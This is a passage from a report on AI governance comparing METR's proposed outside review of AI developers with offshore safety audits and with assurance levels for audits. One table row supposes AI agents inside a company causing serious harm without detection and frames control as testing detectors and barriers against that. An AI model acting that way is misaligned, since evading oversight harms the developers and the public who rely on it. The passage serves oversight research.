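| Control | Whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them | Testing detectors and other barriers |
| AI research acceleration | How far automation is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities inside the company | Checking whether a hazard has outgrown the equipment meant to contain it |

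The question about training goes further than the offshore practice of counting faults, because METR would look for evidence of whether a drop in incidents was real. The part on control is closest to verification, because it concerns working safeguards and does not depend on a model behaving naturally in a test. METR has tried its approach in two exercises, whereas nobody has yet done an audit at Brundage and colleagues' highest level.

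The proposal meets the offshore standard for independence and improves on offshore practice by informing the public. It also separates the examination from the release of any one model.

The METR proposal is much less complete in scope than an offshore list, which covers every route to a major accident. METR's questions concern loss of control and leave out misuse by customers, such as help with biological weapons. Other evaluators would have to cover those risks, and somebody would have to check for gaps between the evaluations. The proposal also relies heavily on METR. If METR misjudged a company, another evaluator might not have the access needed to notice. Developers would take part by agreement, and the proposal cannot oblige them to fix the problems METR finds.

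The two proposals would work well together. METR's questions could define part of an audit, and an assurance level could show readers how far METR had been able to check the answers. Neither would give a regulator the power to require the audit or act on it. METR's *AI action plan comment* separately recommends that US officials consider requiring outside oversight of developers' plans for public safety and national security above some threshold of scale, and stronger security and internal controls above some threshold of capability.
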